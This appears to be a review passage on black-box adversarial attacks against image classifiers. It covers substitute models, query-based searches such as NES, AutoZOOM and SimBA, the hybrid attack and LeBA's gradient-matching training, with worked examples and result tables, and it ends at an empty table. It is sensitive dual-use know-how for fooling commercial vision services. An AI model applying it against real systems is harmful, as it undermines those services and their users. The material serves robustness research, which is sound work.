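# Refining Substitute Models with Query Feedback in Black-Box Attacks on Image Classifiers

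## Substitute models, query feedback and the question of cost

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. An attacker who has the network's weights can easily make one by computing the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that increases the classifier's error fastest, and altering the picture in that direction.

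Companies that sell image recognition over the internet usually keep their networks private, so an outsider can only send pictures and read the answers. This is called the black-box setting. The classifier under attack is the target, and a query is one picture sent to it together with the answer it returns. Attackers can't compute the target's gradients in this setting, so many use the gradients of a substitute (also called a surrogate or local model), which is their own classifier for the same task. Some attacks also retrain the substitute on the target's answers during the attack. Researchers disagree on whether this retraining is worth the queries and computing time it takes.

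### The attacker's goal and limits

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines the usual score-based setting as one in which the attacker may send any picture and receives the probability of every class. Some attacks instead use logits, the raw numbers that the network turns into probabilities. Both are score feedback, which greatly reduces the number of queries an attack needs. Against a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the paper's attack needed a median of 11,550 queries with all the probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the top label alone.

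The attacker starts from a seed, an original picture x that the target correctly classifies as y. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target assigns the altered picture x′ to any class except y. A targeted attack is harder because the target must assign x′ to one class chosen beforehand, the goal class. In both cases x′ must stay close to x. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, write this limit as ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p sets how distance is measured. With p = 2 (L2), the distance is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. With p = ∞ (L-infinity), it is the largest change to any single pixel value. The same change can give very different distances under the two measures. For example, a colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels holds about 268,000 values, and changing each by 0.05 gives an L-infinity distance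 of 0.05 but an L2 distance of about 26.

To use score feedback, the attacker needs a single number that falls as the attack gets closer to success, commonly the margin loss. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of twenty black-box attacks, defines this loss for an untargeted attack as the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. The attack has succeeded once the loss drops below zero.

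Suppose the target model scores a photograph of a cat as 0.70 cat, 0.20 dog and 0.10 fox, so the margin between cat and dog is 0.50. After a small change to the image, the scores are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and the margin is 0.05. An attacker who could read only labels would see no progress, because the label is still "cat", even though the margin has fallen by nine-tenths. Another change gives scores of 0.38, 0.47 and 0.15, which makes the margin −0.09 and the label "dog".

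For targeted attacks, *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) uses a loss equal to the highest log-probability among the other classes minus that of the target class, with a floor at zero. If the attacker had wanted "fox", the same three answers would give losses of 1.95, 1.10 and 1.14. The step that completed the untargeted attack would have slightly increased the targeted loss.

### Transfer and query search

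In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial example entirely on the substitute and then tries it on the target, which takes one query per attempt. The example often fails to transfer, meaning that it doesn't fool the target too. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, saw at most 0.2% of examples transfer from any single substitute, and 3.4% from an ensemble of several. Cheng and colleagues attribute this weakness to the fact that a pure transfer attack cannot correct course when the substitute's gradient points in a direction that is harmless to the target.

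TIMI is a transfer attack designed to lose fewer examples this way. It changes the picture in many small steps and carries momentum, a running total of earlier gradients, from one step to the next. It also smooths each gradient across neighbouring pixels, which approximates averaging the gradients of slightly shifted copies of the picture and makes the result depend less on one particular substitute. Suya and colleagues credit both ideas with better transfer but left them out of their experiments, so their 3.4% is not an upper limit.

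Query search works on the target directly. The attacker makes small changes to the image, reads the target's scores, and keeps adjusting until the target misclassifies it. ZOO, the oldest well-known version, estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, with two queries for each. A single full gradient for a 299 × 299 pixel image therefore takes more than half a million queries. Later methods need far fewer queries, and three of them recur in work on substitutes.

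NES (Ilyas and colleagues) estimates the gradient using random noise. For each noise pattern, it queries the target twice, once with the pattern added to the picture and once with it subtracted, then averages the patterns, weighted by the returned scores. The attacker moves the picture one step using the sign of that estimate and clips the result to the L-infinity limit.

AutoZOOM compares the loss at the current picture with the loss a short way along one random direction, so each step takes only two queries. It also searches a much smaller space, with about 1% of the original dimensions on ImageNet, and enlarges the result to full size with a simple resizer or a small network trained beforehand. After the first successful attack, it uses more queries to estimate the gradient more accurately and shrink the visible change.

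SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), searches for a perturbation without estimating a gradient. It draws directions at random from a fixed set of either single pixels or low-frequency wave patterns. It tries a step forward along each direction, then a step backward, and keeps a step if it makes the true class less probable (or, in a targeted attack, the target class more probable). The directions are orthogonal and never reused, so the total change grows slowly. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) states that after T steps of size ε, the squared L2 distance from the original image is at most Tε². A thousand steps of 0.2 therefore change the image by an L2 distance of at most about 6.3.

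These searches usually succeed. NES reached the target class for 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images. AutoZOOM did so for all 50 that Tu and colleagues tried, using a mean of 13,525 queries. On the small images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes, AutoZOOM's best configuration needed only 259. The attacker can also combine the two routes by starting the search from a failed transfer attempt instead of the original image, which is called a warm start.

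### Building a substitute from queries alone

All of this leaves open where the substitute comes from. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker with no large training set and no scores, who sees only the target's top label. Their method is a loop:

1. Collect a small set of pictures suited to the task and query the target for their labels.
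2. Train a substitute on the labelled set.
3. For each picture in the set, find which way each pixel must move to raise the substitute's output for the picture's label, and make a new picture by moving every pixel a small fixed step that way.
4. Query the target for the labels of the new pictures, add them to the set and return to step 2.

The third step directs queries to regions where the substitute's output changes quickly, because labels are most needed there to locate the boundary between classes. When random noise replaced this step, the substitutes failed to learn.

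Papernot and colleagues tested the loop on MetaMind, an online service that had trained a network for them on MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. After six rounds, 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on the substitute fooled the target when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They reported using 6,400 queries, or 100 × 2⁶, which assumes 100 starting images and a set that doubles every round. But the substitute that produced the 84.24% result started from 150 images, for which the same formula gives 9,600 queries.

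Two of the paper's smaller results matter more here than its main one. A substitute that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad reached only 67.00% accuracy on MNIST, against 81.20% for one that started from real test images, yet its adversarial examples still transferred to the target 78.72% of the time. In a separate test, extra training rounds raised transfer by only 3 to 9% where the limit on pixel changes was 0.3 or less, and slightly lowered it where the limit was looser, although each extra round doubled the number of queries. So a substitute can become clearly better at imitating the target without becoming much more useful for crafting attacks.

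Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, limited the doubling of the training set to the first three rounds and after that extended only a random sample of 400 pictures per round. Ten rounds then took 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. They also attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial images after 800 queries each. On Amazon's model, an eightfold increase to 6,400 queries raised the error rate by a quarter of a percentage point when the substitute was a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, and by more than nine points when it was a neural network. Amazon's own model turned out to be a logistic regression, which probably explains why so few labels were enough for a substitute of the same kind.

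Li, Yi and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, tried to choose the queries whose labels would improve the substitute most, rather than sampling at random. They first used stronger white-box attacks to make candidate images that cross the substitute's class boundaries. Each round, they sent the target ten candidates, selecting those about which the substitute was least certain and favouring those far from any image already in the set, so that the queries would not bunch together. They counted the queries needed before examples made on the substitute reduced the target's accuracy to 10%, chance level for ten classes.

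| Queries to reduce the target to 10% accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot-style loop | over 10,000 | over 25,600 |
| Selection by uncertainty alone | over 1,600 | over 5,000 |
| Selection by uncertainty and spread | 600 | 400 |

The CIFAR-10 figure of 400 should be treated with some caution. When Li and colleagues labelled every candidate without any selection, their best result after 25,600 queries still left the target with about 26% accuracy, and it is hard to see how 400 well-chosen labels could beat that by so much. The MNIST result has no such gap. Both datasets contain tiny images in ten classes, and a year later Suya and colleagues judged that training a substitute through queries had worked only on very small datasets. In much of the later work, researchers therefore start from a network already trained for the task and consider only whether to adjust it.

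### How the queries are counted

Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries beyond a free allowance. At that rate, ZOO's average of 2.2 million queries for one targeted ImageNet example would cost about $5,300, and AutoZOOM's 13,525 about $32. When attacks have closer query counts, comparisons depend heavily on which average is used and whether it includes the seeds on which an attack failed. In the following invented case, two attacks each try five seeds and stop at 10,000 queries.

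| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per seed | 100, 100, 200, 4,000, 5,600 | 600, 700, 800, 900, failure at 10,000 |
| Success rate | 100% | 80% |
| Mean, successes only | 2,000 | 750 |
| Mean, failure counted as 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Median, successes only | 200 | 750 |

Averaged over successful seeds only, A uses almost three times as many queries as B. A is ahead if the mean includes B's failed seed, and A's median is also much lower. With a lower cap of 1,000 queries per seed, B is ahead again, succeeding on four seeds while A succeeds on three.

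Published figures have the same problem. Tu and colleagues report the mean number of queries to the first success, which excludes pictures where the attack failed, and ZOO failed on 12 of their 50 ImageNet pictures. Their settings allowed ZOO about 5.1 million queries per picture. Counting each failure at that maximum would raise its mean from 2.2 million to about 2.9 million, so in this case the usual method makes the less efficient attack look better than it was. Ilyas and colleagues report a median of 11,550 queries under an L-infinity limit, while AutoZOOM's 13,525 is a mean for an attack that penalises L2 distance, so the two figures do not show which method needs fewer queries. Mahmood and Rathbun point out more generally that success rates obtained under different rules may not be comparable at all.

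The queries used to train a substitute are hard to assign to individual seeds because they serve all of them. Papernot and colleagues used 6,400 queries to train one substitute and attacked 10,000 test images with it, an average of less than one training query per image. If they had attacked only one image, all 6,400 would count toward it. None of these totals includes computing time.

### Where the disagreement lies

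The case for retraining substitute models is that a query search produces labelled data anyway, and training on it should reduce the number of queries needed for the next adversarial example. Suya and colleagues' hybrid attack retrains its substitutes on this data. A later method, LeBA, trains the substitute to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs.

Cheng and colleagues steer a query search with the gradient of a frozen substitute, whose weights never change during the attack, and focus on deciding how much to rely on that gradient at each step. If a good search can make up for an imperfect substitute, time spent training the substitute further brings little benefit.

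A third position is that the better policy depends on how many inputs the attacker has to alter. For a single image, training the substitute is worthwhile only if it helps enough on that image. In a batch attack, which works through many seeds under one query budget, what the substitute learns from the early seeds may help enough on later ones to justify the training.

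## Retraining on the by-products of earlier attacks

Most attacks discard the target's outputs when a query search ends. An attacker who keeps the queried images and their outputs can train the substitute on them without making more queries, and many of these images lie between the starting images and the target's class boundaries.

Suya and colleagues tested this idea in their hybrid attack, posted in 2019 and presented at USENIX Security in 2020. The attack also uses warm starts, which need no retraining and produced most of the query savings against ordinary targets, so their results should be separated from those of retraining.

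### How the hybrid attack works

The attacker begins with a pool of seeds, several local models already trained for the same task, and access to the target's full scores. The attack then repeats five steps:

1. Choose a seed. In the main experiments the order was random.
2. Craft a candidate on the local models. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the picture in 100 small steps that lower the models' combined loss, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the distance limit.
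3. Send the candidate to the target. If it succeeds, the seed has cost one query and the attacker moves on.
4. If the candidate fails, start a query search from it, using AutoZOOM or NES. The search still measures distance from the original seed, so a warm start doesn't allow a larger change to the picture.
5. Add pictures from the search, with the target's labels, to a training set and tune the local models on it. The attacker does this whether or not the search succeeded.

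Suya and colleagues used three local models against each ordinary target because the three together transferred better than any single one. On CIFAR-10, the best single model reached a transfer rate of 53%, and the three together reached over 63%. On MNIST, the rates were 35% and 60%. They kept the CIFAR-10 models small because deeper networks gave only slightly better results and took far more resources to tune.

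The researchers attacked 1,000 seeds each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with at most 4,000 queries per seed, and 100 seeds on ImageNet. Against ordinary models, they aimed for the class the model rated least likely. They also attacked robust models, which had been trained on adversarial examples to resist them. These attacks were untargeted but still much harder. No pixel value could change by more than 0.3 on MNIST or 0.05 on the other datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

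The average query count is the total number of queries, including those for failed seeds, divided by the number of adversarial examples found. For instance, AutoZOOM without local models used about 1.47 million queries on the 1,000 seeds for ordinary MNIST and succeeded on 913, or roughly 1,610 queries per adversarial example.

### What the warm start saves

The next table compares attacks that searched only from the original seed with hybrid attacks, which tried a local candidate first and, if it failed, started the search from there. The local models stayed frozen, and all figures are averages over five runs.

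| Target | Search | Direct transfer | Queries per adversarial example, seed → candidate | Success rate, seed → candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 → 282 | 91.3% → 98.9% |
| MNIST, ordinary | NES | 62.8% | 3,284 → 1,000 | 77.5% → 89.2% |
| MNIST, robust | AutoZOOM | 3.1% | 50,102 → 49,776 | 7.5% → 7.5% |
| MNIST, robust | NES | 3.1% | 83,881 → 69,275 | 4.7% → 5.5% |
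| CIFAR-10, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 → 276 | 92.9% → 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | NES | 63.6% | 1,091 → 340 | 98.8% → 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | AutoZOOM | 10.1% | 2,632 → 2,532 | 64.3% → 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | NES | 10.1% | 7,371 → 7,317 | 38.1% → 38.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 44,354 → 30,089 | 95.4% → 98.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | NES | 3.4% | 18,797 → 14,430 | 100% → 100% |

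AutoZOOM needed 82% fewer queries on ordinary MNIST and 77% fewer on ordinary CIFAR-10. The reductions on ImageNet were smaller, at 32% for AutoZOOM and 23% for NES. The paper gives the ImageNet limit as 10,000 queries per seed, but some runs averaged more than that across all seeds, so the real limit was presumably higher.

Part of the reduction in queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 came from direct transfer, since more than 60% of the seeds needed only one query. For the seeds that didn't transfer, AutoZOOM's queries per adversarial example still fell from 3,248 to 770 on MNIST and from 2,143 to 781 on CIFAR-10. ImageNet gives the clearest evidence that warm starts help, because so few candidates transferred directly that nearly all of the reduction must have come from better starting points. A candidate was rarely a worse starting point than the original image. On MNIST, this happened for at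 most 28 of the 1,000 seeds.

An attacker might want to raise the transfer rate further because each additional seed that transfers takes one query instead of several hundred. In the AutoZOOM run on ordinary MNIST, the 628 seeds that transferred took 628 queries in total, while the other 372 took about 278,000.

Warm starts did little against robust targets, and Suya and colleagues suspected that they had used the wrong kind of local model. Ordinary classifiers rely partly on faint patterns that robust ones do not use, so a picture that exploits those patterns may be no closer to fooling a robust target. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the three ordinary local models with two adversarially trained ones. Direct transfer to the robust target rose from 10.1% to 40.7%, and the saving in queries rose from 3.8% to 20.5% with AutoZOOM and from 0.7% to 32.1% with NES. The two robust models'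 transfer rate against the ordinary target was only 18.4%.

Using all five models together didn't help. In a separate test on unseen images, the five-model ensemble had a transfer rate of 63.5% to the ordinary target and 9.5% to the robust one, about the same as the three ordinary models alone. Suya and colleagues guess that PGD lowers the combined loss mainly by fooling the models that are easiest to fool, so the robust ones have little influence.

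Later experiments also favour the warm start. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) combined it with Square Attack, an efficient random-search method. Using candidates from four substitutes, without any retraining, reduced the mean number of queries from 2,317 to 117. ODS-RGF, a more elaborate attack that takes its search directions from the gradients of the same substitutes, averaged 1,242. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, but the gap is large.

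*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) found a similar gain for an attacker who sees only labels. The attack used CLIP, a public model that matches images with captions, to craft starting points for an existing label-only search. Against an ImageNet classifier, the mean number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the test images needed at most 12 queries, so the rest must have averaged about 4,700. Much of the benefit therefore came from starting points that were already adversarial or nearly adversarial.

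### What tuning added

The second set of experiments adds the retraining step. As training data, Suya and colleagues kept the images produced by each step along the estimated gradient, because these approach the target's boundary. They left out the noisy images that NES and AutoZOOM send only to estimate the gradient, so an attack yields less training data than its query count suggests. AutoZOOM uses about half its queries for these noisy images, and NES uses a much larger share.

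The training set started with the 1,000 seeds and their correct labels, then grew as the attack went on. Once it passed 60,000 images on MNIST or 50,000 on CIFAR-10, the size of each dataset's own training set, Suya and colleagues tuned the substitute models on a random sample of that size. To save computing time, they tuned after every 50 seeds on MNIST and every 100 on CIFAR-10. They didn't attempt tuning on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

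They first collected by-products from searches that began at the original seeds, to isolate the effect of tuning from that of warm starts. They then ran the full hybrid attack, with both warm starts and tuning. In both cases they measured transfer on 1,000 images that the attack had not used, so the starting rates differ slightly from those in the previous table.

| Target | Search | Transfer before tuning | After tuning, searches from seeds | After tuning, searches from candidates |
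|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 60.6% | 64.4% | 74.7% |
| MNIST, ordinary | NES | 60.6% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| MNIST, robust | AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| MNIST, robust | NES | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 65.6% | 8.6% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | NES | 65.6% | 33.4% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | AutoZOOM | 9.4% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | NES | 9.4% | 9.3% | 10.7% |

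Tuning raised transfer rates on MNIST but sharply lowered them on ordinary CIFAR-10. Suya and colleagues suggest that warm starts may make the by-products more useful, since AutoZOOM's transfer rate on ordinary MNIST rose by 14 points with warm starts and only 4 without. The NES result doesn't support this, because the transfer rate for NES was slightly higher without warm starts.

The effect on the cost of the full attack was as follows.

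| Target | Search | Queries per adversarial example, frozen → tuned | Success rate, frozen → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 282 → 194 | 98.9% → 99.5% |
| MNIST, ordinary | NES | 1,000 → 671 | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| MNIST, robust | AutoZOOM | 49,776 → 42,755 | 7.5% → 8.6% |
| MNIST, robust | NES | 69,275 → 51,429 | 5.5% → 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 276 → 459 | 98.2% → 96.3% |
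| CIFAR-10, ordinary | NES | 340 → 427 | 99.8% → 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | AutoZOOM | 2,532 → 2,564 | 65.3% → 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | NES | 7,317 → 7,303 | 38.0% → 37.6% |

On ordinary MNIST, tuning cut the number of queries per adversarial example by about a third with either search. This saving was small compared with that from the warm start. With AutoZOOM, the warm start had already saved 1,328 queries per example, and tuning saved another 88.

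The order is reversed on robust MNIST, where the warm start saved AutoZOOM almost no queries and tuning saved about 7,000 per adversarial example. That saving makes the improvement look larger than it was, because nearly all of it came from a small rise in successes, from about 75 to 86 per thousand seeds. More than nine in ten seeds still failed, most of them after using all 4,000 queries, so a few extra successes change the average a lot.

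Tuning also made the MNIST models much harder to fool. Before tuning, PGD could produce a picture that fooled all three local models for 96.6% of images. After the models were tuned on by-products from NES, it could do so for only 25.2%. Yet candidates transferred to the target more often. An attacker who judged the tuned models by PGD's success rate against them would have wrongly concluded that tuning had made them useless.

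On ordinary CIFAR-10, tuning the local models increased the queries needed per adversarial example by 66% for AutoZOOM and 26% for NES. AutoZOOM still needed only 459 queries with tuned models, compared with 1,203 without local models, so tuning lost about a fifth of the reduction from the warm start. Queries rose much less than the fall in transfer from 65.6% to 19.7% might suggest, partly because the first 100 seeds were attacked before any tuning. Failed candidates from the tuned models may also have remained fairly good starting points, and the seeds that stopped transferring were probably among the easier ones to attack by search.

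Retraining made little difference on the robust CIFAR-10 model. The transfer rate rose by about one percentage point with either search method, while the number of queries changed by little more than 1% and success rates fell slightly.

### Why CIFAR-10 may have gone wrong

Suya and colleagues say they don't clearly understand the failure, but offer two related guesses. The first is that by-products lack variety. On CIFAR-10, every picture from one search stays within 0.05 of the same seed in each pixel value, so a search of several hundred steps adds several hundred near-copies of one photograph. The second is that pictures from partway through an attack are more likely to be outliers, meaning unusual or unnatural examples. They cite earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, who found that MNIST models learn well from outliers, while CIFAR-10 models learn better from typical examples.

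Both guesses fit the results, but other differences between the two datasets could also explain them. For example, the distance limit was six times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, so the by-products of each search could spread further from the seed. An experiment that varied only the limit on CIFAR-10 would show whether this mattered.

The difference between the two searches gives some support to the first guess. AutoZOOM adds many more pictures per query than NES, and its by-products did more harm on ordinary CIFAR-10. By-products also did less harm with warm starts, which shorten the searches and so produce fewer near-copies of each seed. But Suya and colleagues don't report how many by-products each run added, so this pattern is only suggestive.

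Training on slightly altered images doesn't have to ruin a CIFAR-10 classifier. *AMUN* (2025), a paper on machine unlearning (making a trained model forget chosen training images), reports a test in which such a classifier trained for 20 more epochs, or passes through the data, on its usual training images plus adversarial examples with wrong labels. Its test accuracy stayed close to that of a copy trained further on the usual images alone. Accuracy fell more with only the adversarial examples, but the classifier remained fairly accurate.

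This doesn't refute Suya and colleagues' explanation, because *AMUN* measured accuracy and they measured transfer. Papernot and colleagues' trackpad experiment had already shown that a much less accurate substitute can still produce examples that usually transfer. The opposite may have happened on CIFAR-10, with the tuned models still classifying ordinary photographs well but no longer sharing the target's weaknesses.

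Tuning may also have made the CIFAR-10 models robust, as it did on MNIST. The two adversarially trained local models had a transfer rate of 18.4% to the ordinary CIFAR-10 target, close to the 19.7% for AutoZOOM's tuned models. The similarity could be a coincidence. Measuring how often PGD still fooled the tuned CIFAR-10 models would be an easy check, but Suya and colleagues give that figure only for MNIST.

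### Two proposed remedies

Suya and colleagues proposed two ways to prevent the damage and left both for future work. The first is to tune on a mixture of normal seeds and by-products. Their training set already contained the 1,000 original seeds, so in practice this would mean changing the proportions. Once the CIFAR-10 set reached its cap of 50,000, the seeds could make up at most 2% of each sample, and their share kept shrinking as by-products accumulated. An attacker could reserve half of every sample for natural photographs, and would already have plenty of them if they had trained the local models.

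The other remedy is to freeze some of the local models, so that bad training data can't spoil the whole ensemble. This would probably limit the damage, but it might also limit the benefit. When Suya and colleagues mixed ordinary and robust models, the ensemble behaved almost as if the robust ones weren't there. If tuning makes models harder to fool, PGD may concentrate on the frozen ones in the same way, and the attacker would be training models that hardly affect the candidates.

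Neither remedy appears to have been tested directly since. In *USENIX Security 2020*, an online summary of their paper, the same researchers say that tuning helped only on small datasets such as MNIST and that it is an open question whether it can work on complex ones. Three years later, Suya, Suri and colleagues listed several newer attacks that tune substitutes on query results, but those attacks change other parts of the method. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced LeBA, which updates a single substitute with a different training loss. *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presented QueryNet, which trains several substitutes on past queries alone, so it has no natural photographs to mix in and no pretrained models to protect.

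The method most similar to the first remedy comes from model extraction, where the aim is to copy the target's predictions. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), each substitute trains on newly generated pictures and then on a random batch of earlier ones, which the attacker stores with the target's labels. This replay is meant to stop the substitute from forgetting what it learned earlier in the attack. However, the stored pictures are synthetic, and a method that preserves a substitute's predictions may not preserve how well its adversarial examples transfer.

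*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), however, describes the gains from updating substitutes with query feedback as "very slight". Its own attack uses the target's answers only to adjust how much weight each substitute gets when crafting an image. This takes less work than retraining and avoids the risk of damaging a good model. But it limits the attacker to what the existing substitutes can do together, which is a serious restriction if none of them closely resembles the target.

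## Training the substitute to match the target's gradients

Suya and colleagues suspected that their by-products damaged the CIFAR-10 models because so many were near-copies of one photograph. A later attack uses near-copies by training the substitute on the difference between them. If a small change to a few pixels lowers the target's confidence by a known amount, the substitute's gradient should predict that drop, and the attacker can retrain the substitute until it does.

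Yang and colleagues presented this attack, LeBA (Learnable Black-Box Attack), at NeurIPS in 2020. LeBA combines SimBA++, a query attack that uses a frozen substitute, with a training method called High-Order Gradient Approximation (HOGA). The training is the only difference between the two attacks, so comparing their query counts shows its effect.

### SimBA++: transfer and query search in turn

SimBA chooses its next direction at random. Yang and colleagues first changed it to favour pixels where the substitute's gradient is large, because different networks tend to react to the same parts of a picture. They call this version SimBA+. SimBA++ also runs TIMI, the transfer attack with momentum and smoothing, at regular intervals:

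1. Run ten steps of TIMI on the substitute, starting from the current picture, and send the result to the target. Keep it if it lowers the loss.
2. Save the substitute's gradient, which has one entry for each pixel value.
3. Pick one pixel value at random, with a probability proportional to the absolute size of its gradient entry.
4. Spread that pixel value over its neighbours with a Gaussian blur, which gives a small soft patch. As in SimBA, try adding the patch and then subtracting it, here with a step size of 0.1, and keep the first change that lowers the loss.
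5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, returning to step 1 every 20 rounds, until the target misclassifies the picture or the queries run out.

TIMI is clearly meant to run once every 20 rounds, which is the default in *run_attack.py*, the script released with the paper. Read literally, the paper's pseudocode would instead run it in 19 rounds out of 20.

TIMI changes the whole picture at once and often fools the target immediately. When it fails, it still gives the pixel search a better starting point. Yang and colleagues think that alternating the two also helps the attack escape local minima, which are pictures that no small step can improve although a larger change would. Against Inception-ResNet-V2, the hardest of their five targets, TIMI alone succeeded on 44.5% of pictures, SimBA+ on 92.5% and SimBA++ on 95.8%. These results fit their explanation, but the better starting point alone could also produce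 them.

### What one step reveals about the target

Let x be the picture before one of the small steps and x′ the picture after it. The target gives the true class a probability of p(x) before the step and p(x′) after it. Over a short distance, a smooth function changes by roughly its gradient multiplied by the step, so

log p(x′) − log p(x) ≈ gₜ · (x′ − x)

where gₜ is the gradient of log p at x. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The attacker can't compute gₜ but knows everything else in the formula, since the search has already queried both pictures. Each step therefore shows how steeply the target's log probability rises or falls in one direction. That is only one number, while the full gradient has one for every pixel value.

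The logarithm measures relative change. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 changes it by as much as a fall from 0.080 to 0.076, so steps late in an attack, when the true class already has a low probability, still count.

The attacker can compute the substitute's gradient in full. If s(x) is the substitute's probability for the true class, gₛ is the gradient of log s at x, and the substitute's prediction for the step is gₛ · (x′ − x). HOGA's backward loss is the average squared error of these predictions:

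backward loss = mean of [gₛ · (x′ − x) − γ(log p(x′) − log p(x))]²

The factor γ (gamma) allows for a difference in scale. One network's gradients may be several times as large as another's while pointing in the same direction. SimBA++ makes no use of their overall size, because TIMI divides each gradient by its length and the choice of pixels depends only on relative sizes. Forcing the substitute to match the target's scale would therefore achieve little. γ starts at 3, and after each training batch it moves a tenth of the way towards the ratio observed in that batch:

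new γ = 0.9 × old γ + 0.1 × (sum of |gₛ · (x′ − x)|) ÷ (sum of |log p(x′) − log p(x)|)

HOGA also has a forward loss, the mean of [s(x) − p(x)]², which pulls the substitute's probabilities towards the target's. The total loss is the backward loss plus λ times the forward loss, with λ = 0.01.

The attacker stores every trial from the pixel search in a buffer, whether or not the attack kept the change. When the buffer holds 24 trials, the attacker updates the substitute once, empties the buffer and continues the attack. The attacker leaves out TIMI's queries, presumably because TIMI changes the picture too much for the short-step approximation to hold.

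Some newer attacks still match only the target's probabilities, which seems simpler. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) alternates between training a substitute on the target's outputs for a set of pictures and attacking that substitute. But a substitute can match the outputs closely while its gradient points the wrong way. Suppose a step lowers the target's probability from 0.800 to 0.796 but raises the substitute's from 0.796 to 0.800. Each output is off by only 0.004, so the forward loss is almost zero. With γ at 1, however, the backward loss is about four times that of a substitute that predicted no change. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that Yang and colleagues' paper didn't explain why HOGA works, and this difference between the two losses is probably a large part of the reason.

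### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the substitute's gradient is (0.4, −0.2), and γ is 3. The search raises the first value by 0.1, a step of (0.1, 0), and the target's probability for the true class falls from 0.80 to 0.76.

- The substitute predicts a change of 0.4 × 0.1 + (−0.2) × 0 = 0.04.
- The target's log probability changes by log 0.76 − log 0.80 = −0.0513.
- Multiplied by γ, the observed change is −0.1539.
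- The backward loss is (0.04 + 0.1539)² = 0.0376.

The substitute predicted that the true class would become more likely, but it became less likely. Training therefore lowers the first gradient entry. The error would be zero if that entry were −1.54, but a single update moves it only part of the way there. The step did not involve the second entry, so this trial gives no information about what its value should be. The second entry may still change, because both entries depend on the same weights.

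The observed ratio for the γ update is 0.04 ÷ 0.0513 = 0.78, so γ becomes 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 2.78. Because the ratio uses absolute values, γ can correct the scale of a prediction but not its sign.

If the substitute had given the original picture a probability of 0.70, the forward loss would be (0.70 − 0.80)² = 0.01. Multiplied by λ, that adds only 0.0001 to the total. Steps in a real attack usually change the probability much less than in this example, so the backward loss is far smaller and the forward loss has more influence.

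### Why the training differentiates twice

In ordinary training, the error depends directly on the network's output, so one differentiation is enough to find how the error changes with each weight. The backward loss instead depends on gₛ, a derivative that describes how the substitute's output changes with each pixel value. To reduce this loss, the attacker must find how gₛ changes with the weights, which takes a second differentiation.

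For example, suppose a network has one pixel value x and one weight w, with log s(x) = −wx². The slope with respect to x is −2wx, which equals −1 when w = 1 and x = 0.5. If the attacker estimates from the target's answers that the slope should be −1.2, they can find the necessary change in w by differentiating −2wx with respect to w. This gives −2x, or −1 here, so raising w by 0.2 produces the required slope.

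For a real network, PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual software for training neural networks, can do this automatically by recording the calculation of gₛ as if it were part of the network, then working backwards through that record too. The attacker doesn't need a full table of second derivatives, because each trial contributes a single prediction. An update still takes more time and memory than ordinary training on the same pictures.

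### Results on ImageNet

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures as Cheng and colleagues. The attacks were untargeted and limited to 10,000 queries per picture and an L2 distance of 16.37, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reviewer noted that the changes were visible in the paper's sample pictures. The substitute was ResNet-152, a standard network already trained on ImageNet, and the targets were five other ImageNet networks.

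The figures below are mean queries per successful attack over three runs. The SimBA column uses a slightly improved version of SimBA with the Gaussian blur.

| Target | SimBA | SimBA+ | SimBA++ | LeBA | Saved by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
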